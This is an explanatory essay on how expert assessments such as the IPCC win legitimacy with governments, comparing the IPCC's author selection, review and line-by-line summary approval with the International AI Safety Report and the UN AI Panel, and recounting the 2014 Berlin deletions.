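# The International AI Safety Report and the IPCC: how expert assessments gain legitimacy with governments

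## What a scientific assessment is and why governments accept one

A scientific assessment is a report in which experts judge and summarise existing research for decision-makers, without doing new research. The best-known ones are written by scientists for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose members are governments. According to the IPCC (2024), its reports give governments at all levels a scientific basis for climate policy and underlie negotiations at the UN climate conference. Since 2023 governments have wanted something similar for artificial intelligence, and they now have two sources. The International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report) began at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN AI Panel) consists of 40 experts whom the UN General Assembly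 appointed in February 2026.

People have called both an "IPCC for AI". That is a large claim, because governments that agree on little else about climate change mostly start from the IPCC's findings. The IPCC gained that standing largely because of who writes its reports and what governments do with them. Whether an AI assessment can gain it on equally good grounds depends largely on the same two things.

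| | IPCC | Safety Report | UN AI Panel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Founded | 1988 | 2023 | 2025 (members appointed in February 2026) |
| Who commissioned it | The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme | The UK government, after the Bletchley summit | The UN General Assembly |
| Who writes | Volunteer scientists from around the world | Bengio and a team of experts, with advice from government nominees | The panel's 40 members |
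| How often | A full assessment every five to seven years | Interim version in May 2024, full editions in January 2025 and February 2026 | One summary report a year |

The IPCC's scale and pace both come from its reliance on volunteers. Thousands of them write for it, according to the WMO's *Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC)*, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The IPCC* (2008) says its assessments appear every five to seven years. An AI assessment on that timetable would describe systems that nobody uses any more. But the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), a notice about the Safety Report's advisers and procedures, puts the first full edition only fourteen months after the summit.

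### Between research and policy advice

In 2007 a committee of the US National Research Council compared eight assessment processes, including the IPCC, to learn what had made some of them work. Its report, *Analysis of Global Change Assessments*, defines an assessment as a collective process in which experts review and synthesise scientific knowledge to answer particular questions for the people who will use it.

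Suppose ten laboratories each publish a paper testing whether chatbots help novices plan a biological attack, and six find some help while four find none. A scientific assessment examines whether the four null results came from weaker chatbots or from better experiments, and then tells a minister how sure anyone can be. A policy adviser goes further and recommends whether to license the chatbots.

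The middle task is a matter of judgement. The National Academies committee stressed that an assessment is a social and deliberative process more than an exercise in transcription or deduction, and concluded that neither the standards of science nor those of democratic policymaking are enough on their own to evaluate it. Two competent groups could read the same ten papers and write different summaries, which is why disputes about assessments often become disputes about who took part.

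### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

An assessment needs more than good science to be used. Cash, Clark and colleagues concluded in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003) that efforts to put science to work are more likely to succeed when they raise credibility, salience and legitimacy together. Credibility is the degree to which people believe an assessment is scientifically sound. Salience is its relevance to a choice somebody faces, which depends partly on timing, since a correct answer has little salience if it comes after the vote. Legitimacy is the degree to which those affected regard the process behind the assessment as fair and respectful of their interests.

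The Global Biodiversity Assessment of 1995 was credible but lacked salience. It synthesised the available science to support the UN's biodiversity convention. But *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) reports that the convention's member countries had little interest in the questions the assessors chose and largely ignored the result. The National Research Council attributed this to the lack of a clear mandate from those countries.

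The IPCC initially struggled with legitimacy. Its founders had given priority to credibility, through peer review and strict vetting of participants, but a government can think an assessment's physics is correct and still refuse to negotiate on the basis of it. Participants from developing countries began to object that the process included few scientists and few perspectives from their part of the world.

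People judge all three qualities, and their judgements differ. Most officials cannot check a climate model or an AI safety test themselves. According to Cash and colleagues, they judge credibility indirectly, by looking at how the experts worked, which respected names took part and whether the organisation has been right before. An official who suspects that "interests" settled the result will also discount the science, so an assessment that loses legitimacy can quickly lose credibility.

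Strengthening an assessment in one respect can also weaken it in another. Involving officials early helps experts ask useful questions, but it can expose the science to political pressure and may lead outsiders to distrust the findings. Excluding sceptics and scholars from outside the mainstream may make an assessment more credible to most scientists but less legitimate to people who share the sceptics' doubts. Cash and colleagues argue that relevance, credibility and legitimacy each have a threshold, which varies with the issue and over time, and that an assessment that falls below any one of them will probably have little effect, however well it does on the others.

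The evidence for this framework is weaker than its wide use suggests. The 2002 working paper drew on cases in American water management, agricultural research, El Niño forecasting and North Atlantic fisheries, none of which closely resembles AI, a technology that a few private companies develop. Influence is also hard to measure. The National Academies committee thought it virtually impossible to separate an assessment's effect on a decision from the effects of economic and political pressures. Researchers therefore use credibility, salience and legitimacy as proxies for influence, on the plausible assumption that they make it more likely.

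### What governments add by endorsing an assessment

Endorsement means any act by which a government attaches its name to an assessment, from nominating an adviser to approving the text. Nominating an adviser commits a government to almost nothing, but a government that takes part in the IPCC's line-by-line approval has agreed to every sentence of a summary and will find it awkward to dispute those sentences later.

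The IPCC has said that by endorsing its reports, governments "acknowledge the authority of their scientific content". An archived US government page, *Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC)*, has nearly the same sentence with "legitimacy" in place of "authority". "Legitimacy" seems closer to what a government can give. A ministry can certify that it had its say and will accept a temperature record as a basis for talks, but its signature cannot make the record more accurate.

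A government's endorsement also influences other governments. Cash and colleagues observe that people are more likely to judge information credible or legitimate when others already do. If that holds for states, each endorsement makes the next one easier to obtain, and a conspicuous refusal does more harm than the loss of a single endorsement.

Governments have several reasons to accept a scientific assessment. They have usually asked for it, so it addresses their own questions, and their own experts may have taken part. Perhaps the most important reason is that an assessment that makes no recommendations leaves them free to decide how to respond to its findings. A finance ministry, for example, can accept that seas are rising without agreeing to fund a response.

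Government involvement can make scientists doubt an assessment's independence. The National Research Council found a clear case in the US Climate Change Science Program, which needed approval from senior officials for each of its assessments. Scientists asked whether the government that set the questions could also control the answers. The programme published the text from before and after the government's review so that anyone could trace the changes, but some scepticism remained.

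### Four meanings of "neutral"

The IPCC describes its work as "policy-relevant and yet policy-neutral, never policy-prescriptive". Defenders of AI assessments make similar claims, and critics deny them, often without meaning the same thing by the word. A person who calls an assessment neutral may mean any of the following:

- It recommends no policy. The authors may describe what a carbon tax or a licensing rule would do, and they leave the choice to governments.
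- It is independent of those who pay for it or whom its findings affect, including governments and companies.
- Its authors are balanced across regions, disciplines and opinions.
- It reports disagreement fairly, so that a reader can see what experts dispute and why.

This list is meant for comparing the three bodies, none of which uses it officially. It is useful because an assessment can meet one criterion and fail another. For example, few people would call a report written by ten employees of AI companies independent, even if it made no recommendations. A panel with a member from every region may be well balanced even if governments with an interest in the outcome chose all its members.

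Official promises tend to cover only part of the list. The IPCC's archived mandate, for instance, says that its reports "should be neutral with respect to policy", which concerns recommendations and does not cover who the authors are. The UK government notice on the Safety Report puts more weight on diverse expertise and disagreement. It says that authors should acknowledge where and why experts differ, and that the report can record dissenting views.

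Avoiding recommendations is also easier in some subjects than in others. The National Academies study separates process assessments, which describe the state of the natural world and what causes it to change, from impact assessments, which inevitably involve value judgements. Process assessments can avoid costs, benefits and attitudes to risk, which makes credibility and legitimacy easier to achieve. An AI assessment that covered only what current systems can do would resemble a process assessment. Assessing AI risk requires deciding which harms to give a chapter, and how much space to give a disaster that may never happen compared with an injury that is already common. A reasonable government might dispute those choices even if the assessment recommended no laws.

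### How the "IPCC for AI" arose in 2023

By the summer of 2023, several proposals for an intergovernmental expert body on AI were in circulation. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) was probably the most careful. It sketched four possible institutions, including a Commission on Frontier AI that would convene experts to build scientific consensus on the opportunities and risks of advanced systems. The commission was modelled on the IPCC, the IPCC's counterpart for biodiversity and the panel that assesses the ozone layer. The paper argued that some AI risks may call for international action before any harm appears, and that governments can hardly prepare together when experts do not agree on where the technology is going.

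Ho and colleagues were not confident that an AI commission would work. They noted that a recent IPCC report had 234 authors from 66 countries and drew on some 14,000 scientific papers, while research on the risks of advanced AI was thin. Governments nominate experts to the IPCC, but a mature discipline helps protect those experts from political pressure, and Ho and colleagues pointed out that an AI commission would lack that protection. Broad representation might make consensus even harder. They judged the aim worthwhile in most circumstances but doubted that a broadly representative commission could achieve it. They suggested that the pace of AI might call for scientific advisory panels that were "less institutionalized and politically authoritative".

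The idea reached a wider public in October 2023, as the British government prepared its AI safety summit. In the *Financial Times* of 19 October, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, called for an International Panel on AI Safety. *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (Suleyman and Schmidt, 2023) proposed that the panel regularly evaluate AI's capabilities and risks without doing primary research or proposing policy. Six days later Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind, told the *Guardian* that oversight of the industry could start with a body similar to the IPCC (Milmo, 2023, *Treat risks of AI as seriously as climate crisis*). On 27 October the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, published a fuller version with seven signatories, among them Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic.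 *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) called for a global membership, stable funding, freedom from commercial bias and as much independence from politics as possible.

These October proposals adopted the IPCC's reliance on scientists but left out its diplomats. Suleyman and Schmidt wanted computer scientists and researchers to staff and lead the panel "rather than political appointees or diplomats". Scientists write the IPCC's reports, but diplomats sit in the meetings that approve the summaries, which is a large part of why governments feel bound by them. A panel without diplomats would be quicker and might well be more credible to scientists, but it would need some other way to win over a government that disliked its findings.

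Several of the people who asked for an impartial assessor ran, or had run, companies that it would assess, which made independence awkward from the start. The academic paper also had authors from Google DeepMind and OpenAI alongside university researchers. Involving the companies had a practical benefit, because they held much of the evidence about the most advanced systems. Suleyman and colleagues put the protection of corporate intellectual property under the heading "Impartial", reasoning that companies would share detailed information only with a body they felt comfortable with. That may be true, but a company's comfort is a strange test of impartiality, and this reasoning leaves open what the panel should do when a company would rather not share.

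The Bletchley summit in November 2023 announced a report on the science of AI safety but did not found a permanent panel. The UK commissioned Bengio to chair the report. An Expert Advisory Panel (the Advisory Panel) advises him; by July 2025, according to the UK government, it covered 30 countries, the European Union, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the United Nations. The arrangement resembled the lighter kind of advisory panel that Ho and colleagues, including Bengio, had suggested in July 2023. The UN General Assembly did not create a standing panel of its own until 2025.

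## How the IPCC chooses its authors and reviews their drafts

Governments begin to shape an IPCC report years before they meet to approve its summary. They decide to produce the report, elect the scientists who lead it, agree its outline and nominate many of its possible authors. The elected scientists make the final choice of authors, who then write the chapters. Appendix A to the Principles Governing IPCC Work (IPCC, 2013) sets out the whole procedure. Governments adopted the appendix in 1999 and have revised it repeatedly since.

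### Electing the Bureau and agreeing an outline

A new assessment cycle begins when the IPCC plenary, the meeting of all 195 member governments, decides to produce another assessment. The plenary elects the IPCC Bureau, the scientists who lead the cycle and select its authors. It elected the present Bureau in July 2023, at the start of the seventh cycle. The IPCC has three working groups. Working Group I covers the physical science of climate change, Working Group II covers its impacts and how to adapt to them, and Working Group III covers mitigation, which mostly means cutting emissions. Two co-chairs lead each group, one from a developed country and one from a developing country.

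Governments compete for seats on the Bureau. In *A New Assessment Cycle*, Hannah Hughes explains that a country with a Bureau member can also send an official to Bureau meetings. About 50 people attend these meetings, compared with about 280 at a plenary, and officials can use them to test a proposal and gather support before the plenary discusses it. Most Bureau members have a reputation for independence from their governments, but Bert Bolin, the IPCC's first chair, wrote that some came with political instructions.

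The developed-country co-chairs have the most influence, partly because their governments pay for and host the technical support units. Each unit has five to ten staff, who coordinate a working group's authors and keep them to the timetable. Only eight countries have ever hosted one. *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel*, which Hughes wrote for the designers of a possible panel on drug-resistant infections, argues that this arrangement has let the scientific outlook and research networks of the developed-country co-chairs dominate the assessments. Hughes adds that the IPCC has lately tried harder to give the developing-country co-chairs staff support too.

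The Bureau then calls a scoping meeting to draft the report's outline. Governments, Bureau members and observer organisations (non-profit and intergovernmental bodies that the plenary has admitted) nominate participants, and the Bureau members of the relevant working group choose among the nominees. The plenary uses this draft to decide whether to have a report, and settles its scope, outline, schedule and budget. Governments disputed the seventh cycle's outlines and timetable in 2025, though they agreed on the outlines that February.

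An outline is a list of chapter titles and bullet points that hundreds of authors follow. The Paris Agreement of 2015 created the Global Stocktake, a regular review of countries' collective progress. Governments then agreed an outline for Working Group I that required the opening chapter to present the physical science in the context of that review. All the IPCC's member governments together decide the chapter topics before the authors start, so a government that later dislikes a topic has usually already agreed to its inclusion.

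### From 3,771 nominees to 664 authors

Governments, observer organisations and Bureau members can nominate authors, but in practice most candidates put themselves forward. They apply to their country's "national focal point", often the ministry responsible for the environment or the weather service, which assesses the applications and forwards some of them (Tandon, 2025, *IPCC's seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south*). Hughes found that some governments forward every name.

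Each working group's Bureau members choose from these lists, and they may add experts they know from their publications. They must aim for a range of scientific views and regions, a balance of men and women, and a mix of newcomers and people with IPCC experience. They then report to the plenary on how far they succeeded. Hughes describes the final lists as subject to the plenary's approval, whereas the rules give governments only "general guidance and review" of the selection, but in either case no single government can appoint an author.

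For its seventh assessment cycle, the IPCC (2025) received 3,771 nominations and appointed 664 experts from 111 countries. Of these experts, 51% came from developing countries and economies in transition (mostly former communist states), and 46% were women. In the sixth cycle, the shares were 44% and 33%. In the fifth, which ended in 2014, they were about 30% and 25%, according to IISD, a think tank that reports on UN negotiations.

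| Role | Task | Who chooses them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coordinating lead author | Runs a chapter, usually with one colleague, so that each has a leader from a developed and a developing country | The Bureau |
| Lead author | Synthesises the literature for part of a chapter and shares responsibility for its content | The Bureau |
| Contributing author | Supplies text, figures or data on a particular point | The chapter's authors |
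| Review editor | Checks that authors deal properly with comments, without drafting any text | The Bureau |
| Expert reviewer | Comments on drafts | Anyone with relevant expertise can register |

Some of these volunteers get research support or time off teaching.

Before confirming the appointments, the IPCC checked every author for conflicts of interest, under rules it introduced after a dispute in 2010. The rules do not exclude people whose employers have a stake in the findings. Tandon's count of the seventh-cycle authors includes an employee of the oil company Saudi Aramco and five people from a Saudi petroleum research centre.

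A hostile government can make it harder for its scientists to take part. During the sixth cycle, the US National Park Service refused to pay for its science adviser, Patrick Gonzalez, to attend meetings. He went at his own expense, under his university affiliation. Tandon reports that early in 2025 the Trump administration ordered federal climate scientists to stop work on IPCC activities, and that the usual federal nomination process broke down. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which had eight authors in the sixth cycle, now has one, listed as retired. But the United States still has 55 authors, more than any country except the United Kingdom. Observer organisations can also nominate authors, so a government that withdraws its support cannot keep all its experts out.

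### Two rounds of review, and the comments on record

IPCC authors must give priority to peer-reviewed work. They may use reports from governments, industry and research institutes if they check the quality themselves, but they may not use blogs or social media. In AI, this rule would exclude a company's blog post about its latest model, but not necessarily the model's technical report.

Outside experts normally have eight weeks to comment on the First Order Draft, the chapter teams' first complete version. The authors revise it and send the Second Order Draft to experts and governments at the same time. They include a first draft of the Summary for Policymakers, a short version whose wording governments and authors later agree on together. Each government sends one combined set of comments. Governments alone then comment on the summary in a further round.

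The IPCC (2024) counted 78,007 review comments on the sixth-cycle report of Working Group I: 23,462 on the first draft, 51,387 on the second and 3,158 in the final government round. They came from 1,891 individual experts and 47 governments, according to an IPCC infographic, so about a quarter of the member governments commented. Authors must reply in writing to every comment on the first two drafts, which came to an average of roughly 320 replies for each of the 234 authors.

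Reviewers must keep the drafts confidential, but once a report is final, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the replies, and names almost every commenter. The IPCC's *Second Order Draft Review Comments and Responses* for the chapter on observed changes in the climate, for example, includes comment 130471, from Panmao Zhai of China. Zhai noted that some chapters gave the uncertainty in temperature trends as a range from the 10th to the 90th percentile and others from the 5th to the 95th, and he asked the authors to settle on one.

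To illustrate his point with invented numbers, suppose the best estimate of a warming trend is 0.20°C per decade, with a standard deviation of 0.05°C. The 10–90% range runs from about 0.14 to 0.26, and the 5–95% range from about 0.12 to 0.28. If two chapters each used a different range, a reader might conclude that one team had better data, even though the measurements are identical. The authors replied "Accepted" and wrote that they now used the wider range throughout, calculated as 1.645 standard deviations on either side of the estimate, which covers 90% of a normal distribution.

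Zhai was a co-chair of Working Group I, so the authors had good reason to take him seriously. But they also acted on a complaint from a reviewer in France, who found many references dated "9999" in the chapter on future climate. No journal had yet accepted these papers. The authors replied in the IPCC file for that chapter that they had since updated the references or deleted the citations.

Other replies are curt. When Mostafa Jafari of Iran asked for more on how social conditions affect adaptation, the reply in another IPCC file was "Rejected. Adaptation is assessed in WGIII." In fact, Working Group II assesses adaptation. Jafari's point probably did belong in another volume, but the mistake suggests that an author with hundreds of replies to write can give little care to each. Because the IPCC publishes the replies, critics can find the bad ones, and anyone who says that the IPCC ignored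 an objection can look up how it was handled.

### Disagreement before governments see the final text

When experts disagree, IPCC authors should, under the panel's rules, identify the competing views that have significant scientific or technical support and give the arguments for each. Describing controversial views is especially important when they bear on the policy debate. Lead authors must also record views that are scientifically or technically valid but cannot be reconciled with the consensus.

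The authors decide which dissenting views count as "valid", and review editors serve as a check on the authors. Each chapter has two to four review editors, normally including a member of the working group's Bureau and an independent expert. They may not be authors or reviewers of the same material. The IPCC created the role after a dispute in 1996.

Review editors sit in on the meetings where authors discuss the comments. They advise on contentious issues and make sure that authors consider every substantive comment and that the text reflects genuine controversies. If significant scientific differences remain, the review editors must ensure that an annex describes them. They also report in writing to the governments in the working group. They cannot overrule the authors, who remain responsible for the text, so their main power is to tell governments when a chapter team has dismissed objections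 without proper consideration.

IPCC authors express most uncertainty with two standard scales, rather than as disputes between named people. Confidence has five levels, from very low to very high, and reflects how strong the evidence is and how far the experts or studies agree. Likelihood is a probability, with "likely" meaning at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%. When the authors consider a finding well enough established, they state it as fact without qualifiers.

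The Summary for Policymakers in the IPCC's *Climate Change 2021* states with "high confidence" that the Earth's surface has warmed faster since 1970 than in any other half-century of at least the past 2,000 years. "High" is the second-highest of five confidence levels. It means that the authors found good evidence and broad agreement, and it does not correspond to a percentage. They probably attached a confidence level because, for most of the 2,000 years, they had no thermometer readings and relied on indirect traces of temperature, such as tree rings and ice cores. The summary uses no qualifier when it states that each of the last four decades was warmer than any earlier decade since 1850, a claim that needs only thermometer readings.

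The summary puts the warming between 1850–1900 and 2011–2020 at 1.09°C [0.95 to 1.20]. The brackets show the 90% ("very likely") range, the convention Zhai had asked for.

These scales help officials who cannot read the underlying papers, because the same word means the same thing in every chapter. But "medium confidence" can describe a few studies that agree or many that conflict, and only the chapter shows which. A minister might reasonably respond to the two cases differently. The levels are also judgements that each chapter team reaches through discussion, so they depend partly on who speaks and whom the others listen to.

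### Who has influence inside an author team

The best evidence on this comes from *Inside the IPCC*, for which O'Reilly, Vardy and colleagues followed the sixth assessment cycle for five years, attended twelve week-long meetings of lead authors and conducted more than 200 interviews. The IPCC had never before allowed outside researchers into these meetings. It gave the team no official access to the groups writing the chapters and summaries, but some groups let them in.

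They found that a place on the author list did not guarantee much influence. Some lead authors wrote almost nothing, while contributing authors and junior assistants did large parts of the lead authors' work. Authors who had difficulty joining the discussion had less say in it. The IPCC works in English, which one South American author described as her third language. An African scientist had to fly to another city to apply for a visa for the Delhi meeting, and a colleague from her university was turned back in Frankfurt for lack of a transit visa. Authors on small budgets stayed in cheaper hotels and missed the breakfasts and evening conversations where others settled things informally. Only one of the meetings provided childcare.

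O'Reilly and colleagues concluded that the views of established white men from Europe and America often became over-represented in the final reports, while authors with less standing were more likely to stop arguing their case. Hughes likewise reports that authors judge one another's authority by institution and publication record, which favours people from well-funded universities. Both studies show convincingly how a team can lose a contribution, but they cannot show how the published text would have read with it included. The effect on the text is probably small for a temperature record and larger for a judgement about which climate policies are feasible or fair.

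The charge that rich countries dominate also depends on what one counts. Tandon found that half of the seventh-cycle authors are citizens of countries in the global south, close to the IPCC's own figure of 51%, but only 42% work at institutions there. Of the 59 authors at British institutions, 28 are citizens of other countries, including Kenya and Chile. Citizenship seems the better measure if the worry is that an assessment overlooks how people in poor countries live, while the employer's country matters more for concerns about money, journal access and professional networks. The 42% is the highest share in any set of IPCC assessment reports, although Europe still has more than 200 authors and Africa about 70.

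Choosing different authors would not fully correct the imbalance, because the research they assess is also lopsided. Hughes points out that data are still lacking for some of the regions most vulnerable to climate change. Carbon Brief's *Guest post* on the 2021 report analysed some 13,500 citations and estimated that only 11 were to works in languages other than English. Authors may have read more non-English work than they cited. In a survey of over 150 Working Group I authors and review editors, about 20% said their chapter had assessed literature in other languages.

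The IPCC's leaders accept that representation matters. Jim Skea, the chair, cited the seventh-cycle teams as evidence of "increased diversity" in gender and region. Wealthier governments provide most of the money for a trust fund that often covers some of the travel costs of authors from developing countries. The IPCC also adopted a gender policy in 2020. Many authors told O'Reilly and colleagues that the sixth cycle was far more inclusive than the fifth.

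During the sixth cycle, a Working Group I author complained that his chapter lacked expertise in a subject that was a younger colleague's speciality. When she told him so, he questioned her about who had supervised her. She reported the exchange, and a co-chair raised it in front of nearly 200 authors. The support unit hired specialists to run workshops on inclusive communication at the next two meetings. An author from the global south said the training had given her group more confidence to speak. But attendance was voluntary, the sessions came at the end of long working days, and some authors observed that the colleagues who most needed them stayed away.

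## How governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line

After answering the review comments, the authors meet the governments to agree on the wording of the summary. In April 2014, delegates from 107 countries spent six days in Berlin on the report of Working Group III, which covers ways to cut emissions. Its authors had condensed more than 2,000 pages into a Summary for Policymakers of about 30 pages. At the end of the week, the governments approved the summary and accepted the full report.

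To approve a summary, governments must agree on every sentence and figure in it, with the authors in the room. To accept a full report, they agree that it is comprehensive and balanced, without discussing each line. If governments cannot agree on part of a summary, they can delete that part. After the Berlin meeting, the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research explained in *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments* (2014) that a deletion does not affect the underlying chapters. It also does not affect the Technical Summary, a longer digest that the authors write for specialists.

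Hughes relates in *The Politics of Approval* that John Houghton, a co-chair of Working Group I, once took a 40-page summary to an approval session, where delegates contested every line. The 40 pages eventually became the first Technical Summary, and a shorter text became the Summary for Policymakers.

A government can therefore remove a finding from the summary that ministers and journalists read, but not from the underlying chapters, which specialists read. Authors told Hughes that in most cases only reviewers, peers and students read a whole chapter.

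### From the final draft to the gavel

The drafting team, usually two authors from each chapter, has about two weeks to revise the text after receiving governments' last written comments. Governments may get the revised draft only a day, or even an hour, before the session opens. Hughes found that co-chairs time its release carefully, because governments can prepare firm positions if they get it early and start the week with complaints about the delay if they get it very late.

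At the session, delegations sit in alphabetical order in front of a screen that shows the draft, with the current passage highlighted in yellow. The authors responsible for that passage join the co-chair on the podium and explain which findings in the full report support it. Delegates who want to comment raise their country's sign. The chair presses them for specific wording, and the authors say whether each proposal fits the evidence in their chapter. When nobody else asks to speak, the chair takes the silence as agreement and moves on. In-person sessions last about a week. Delegates are often still on the first few paragraphs at the end of the second day, and most sessions end with delegates working through the night.

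Delegates must base their objections on the content of the full report or on the IPCC's rules, so a delegate with political instructions will argue that a sentence is unclear, unbalanced or too close to recommending a policy, not that the finding is inconvenient. Such arguments are often sincere. De Pryck observed IPCC plenaries from 2014 to 2022 and concludes in *Governmental Approval* that most government comments make the summary clearer, and that some give the authors a useful "reality check".

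One sentence in the Berlin draft stated that greenhouse gas emissions had grown faster in the decade to 2010 than in any of the three decades before it. IISD's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014) records that China and Canada questioned the sentence's accuracy, while Saudi Arabia and India wanted it to cover a longer period. Norway, Germany, Luxembourg and Ireland wanted to keep it. After informal talks, the authors proposed saying that emissions had kept rising since 1970, with "larger absolute decadal increases" in the later years, and everyone agreed. The new sentence is accurate and keeps most of the finding, but ministers are probably less likely to remember it.

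The next argument was about the draft's claim that burning fossil fuels caused 80% of the growth in emissions from 2000 to 2010. Saudi Arabia proposed removing the words "fossil fuels" and, with several other countries, asked for figures from 1970 onwards. Rajendra Pachauri, then chair of the IPCC, warned that newspapers would report that a few countries had suppressed a headline finding. The approved text added the longer period the objectors wanted but kept the finding. It attributes about 78% of the increase from 1970 to 2010, and a similar share from 2000 to 2010, to carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industrial processes.

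When a discussion in the full session gets stuck, the chair moves it to a smaller meeting. If only a few delegations object, they may hold a "huddle" with the authors at the back of the room or in a corridor. If many do, the chair sets up a contact group, a formal parallel meeting with two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. It can last for days. Delegates ask the authors what a term means, and some send photographs of a proposed wording to their capitals. Any text they agree on goes back to the full session, where a delegation that missed the smaller meeting can reopen the argument.

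The authors can refuse wording that the full report does not support. According to De Pryck, the IPCC could hardly change a statement without their consent, because it would face severe criticism if it did. But the authors cannot make governments keep a sentence, even if it is true.

The remaining leverage IPCC authors have is the threat to resign. John Broome, a philosopher who worked on the 2014 Synthesis Report, recalled that governments came close to deleting a paragraph on climate justice. After the authors threatened to resign, the delegates became "suddenly more cooperative", and the two sides reached an agreement the next day.

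Consensus does not strictly require every government to be satisfied. Under IPCC rules in place since 1991, a meeting that cannot reach consensus should explain the differing views and, on request, record them. It can do this in a footnote to the summary or a note in the meeting's report. Governments dislike being named in a footnote. At a session in 1995, Saudi Arabia withdrew an objection when it faced being the only country named in one. A lone objector therefore has a reason to give way, but a group of objectors has much less to fear. When a large group holds out, the meeting usually deletes the disputed text.

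### Berlin, 2014: the dispute over income groups

The most famous deletions came later in the Berlin session. Governments were at the time negotiating what became the Paris Agreement, and they disagreed about whether to keep the 1997 Kyoto Protocol's division, under which only developed countries had emission targets. Any table that sorted countries into groups could affect that argument.

The authors had sorted countries by income, using the World Bank's four categories: low, lower-middle, upper-middle and high. They told the contact group that, of all the indicators they had assessed, income did most to determine a country's emissions. Using four groups also worked best statistically, because it made the countries within each group as alike as possible and the groups as different as possible from one another. The figures showed that emissions from industrialised countries had begun to flatten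 in the previous decade, while those from upper-middle-income countries had grown rapidly (Pidcock, 2014, *IPCC authors discuss how science meets politics in the latest summary*).

Several developing countries objected that income could not "capture history", that the World Bank's categories had no special relevance to climate change, and that sorting countries by their income at one moment would bias the results. They had a point about the bias. If a country was poor in 1970 and then industrialised, the growth that raised its emissions also moved it into the upper-middle group. That group's emissions will therefore appear to climb steeply partly because of how the authors chose its members. Some delegates went further and suggested that the science had been manipulated for political purposes.

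The objectors proposed dividing countries into developed and developing, or into five regions. The authors answered that this would hide the poorest countries, whose emissions remained low, by grouping them with much larger emitters. On the last day, the authors offered to remove the word "income" from the section, except in a footnote on method, and to use four groups that largely matched the old ones. The objectors rejected this as well.

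On the Friday evening Ottmar Edenhofer, a co-chair of Working Group III, told the full session that the contact group had failed. The governments agreed to delete four figures, three that used the income groups and one that used regions. The contact group could not find acceptable wording for the related text either, so two paragraphs and part of a third were deleted too. One country then suggested that the summary at least tell readers where to find the missing material in the full report. China, India, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Egypt were among those that opposed this, and the governments removed even the two references to relevant chapters already in the draft.

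In an interview for *Data Deleted From UN Climate Report Highlight Controversies* (Howard, 2014), David Victor, one of the IPCC report's authors, said that Brazil, China, Malaysia and Saudi Arabia had objected to the original classification. Saint Lucia, Madagascar and Mexico joined the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union in regretting the deletions, so the dispute did not simply set rich countries against poor ones.

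Victor also said that almost none of the 38,000 review comments had hinted at the battle to come. That may be true of the income groups, but the larger quarrel was visible beforehand. Hughes found that in governments' comments on the final draft, developed countries asked for more emphasis on recent emissions, while developing countries wanted more on historical ones. China's government complained that the draft highlighted recent years selectively and left out emissions per person. The larger emitters had also resisted any analysis of country categories years earlier, when governments agreed on the report's outline.

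Governments also cut much of the section on international cooperation that same night. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had helped lead the underlying chapter, described the cuts in an open letter, *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* (Stavins, 2014). The full session reached the section at about 10 p.m. on the Friday and quickly gave up on it. A contact group started work at about 11 p.m., with two hours to find acceptable text. It removed almost 75% of the section, including nearly all the examples, and the full session approved what was left at about 3 a.m.

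Stavins did not blame particular countries or delegates. Many members of the contact group were also negotiators at the UN climate talks, so the IPCC was asking them to approve a critical assessment of agreements that they and their colleagues had negotiated. He called this an "irreconcilable conflict of interest". In a follow-up for Resources, *Understanding the IPCC*, he added that governments had cut the passages because the text clashed with national positions, not because anyone doubted the science.

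The three co-chairs replied in the IPCC's *Thoughts on the Government Approval Process for SPM.5.2 (International Cooperation)* (2014), pointing out that the authors had also agreed to the approved text and that the chapters and the Technical Summary still contained the findings. Stavins had stressed that both documents were "completely untouched". But the authors' agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Stavins later said, in an article from the Rainforest Journalism Fund, that he signed off because he saw no other option and feared that refusing would bring down the whole summary.

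### Whether the deletions did damage

In July 2014 the journal *Science* published three articles by people who had worked on the report, and they disagreed about what had gone wrong.

Victor and two colleagues, Reyer Gerlagh and Giovanni Baiocchi, thought the summary had lost important information about the growth of emissions in middle-income countries and about how trade shifts emissions from the countries that consume goods to those that make them. Victor objected that a few governments could block findings that many scientists had judged robust after years of work and review. He wanted a firmer separation between scientists and diplomats but could not imagine governments agreeing to one. He suggested looking to national assessments for the politically difficult subjects.

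Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha, also lead authors, considered the complaint of government overreach "misleadingly simple". The choice of categories had political implications whoever made it, so excluding governments would not have made the figures neutral. The Stockholm Environment Institute's *Political implications of data presentation* summarises their argument that approval gives governments some ownership that mere acceptance does not, and distinguishes the IPCC's reports from many other technical reports. The three lead authors wanted scientists and officials to talk more, and earlier. Victor told Howard that this was "overly optimistic", because governments with the power to remove inconvenient text will use it however early the conversation starts.

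Edenhofer, writing with Jan Minx, the head of his support unit, took a position between these. He compared scientists to mapmakers, who chart the possible routes, and policymakers to navigators, who choose one. He denied that the document had become a summary "by policymakers", since everything left in it still agreed with the full report. But he regretted losing the evaluation of past climate policies and warned that the IPCC would become less relevant if it could not find a way to include such evaluations in summaries that governments approve.

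All three groups could accept that the surviving text was accurate, but an accurate summary can still mislead by omission, and Edenhofer's defence does not fully address that problem. The approved version contained almost nothing about who was responsible for the recent growth in emissions, so a minister who read only that version would have learned almost nothing about it.

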